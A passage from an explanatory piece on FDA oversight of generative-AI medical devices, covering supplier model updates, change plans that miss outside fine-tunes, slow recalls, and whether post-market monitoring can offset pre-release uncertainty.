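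Many of these devices run on another company's model. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that FDA holds the device maker responsible for evaluating the finished product, but asks how the maker can detect and respond to updates of the underlying model. FDA suggests contracts and technical controls as possible methods. A device maker can't list a model change in its plan if the supplier makes that change without notice.

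A change plan doesn't cover changes made by outsiders. A device maker controls which version it sells, and FDA knows whom to hold responsible. But someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights or publishes a scaffold has made no agreement with a regulator, and the original developer can't promise how they will test their changes. Recalls also depend on an identifiable maker, and they can be slow even when there is one. In Lee and colleagues' study, 59% of the recalls were still unresolved when the study ended, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

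FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if makers monitored their devices closely afterwards. The adverse-event reports are a good reason to be cautious about this trade. It would make sense only if makers measured performance against confirmed diagnoses, because monitoring that relies on reports of harm would miss much of any decline in performance.
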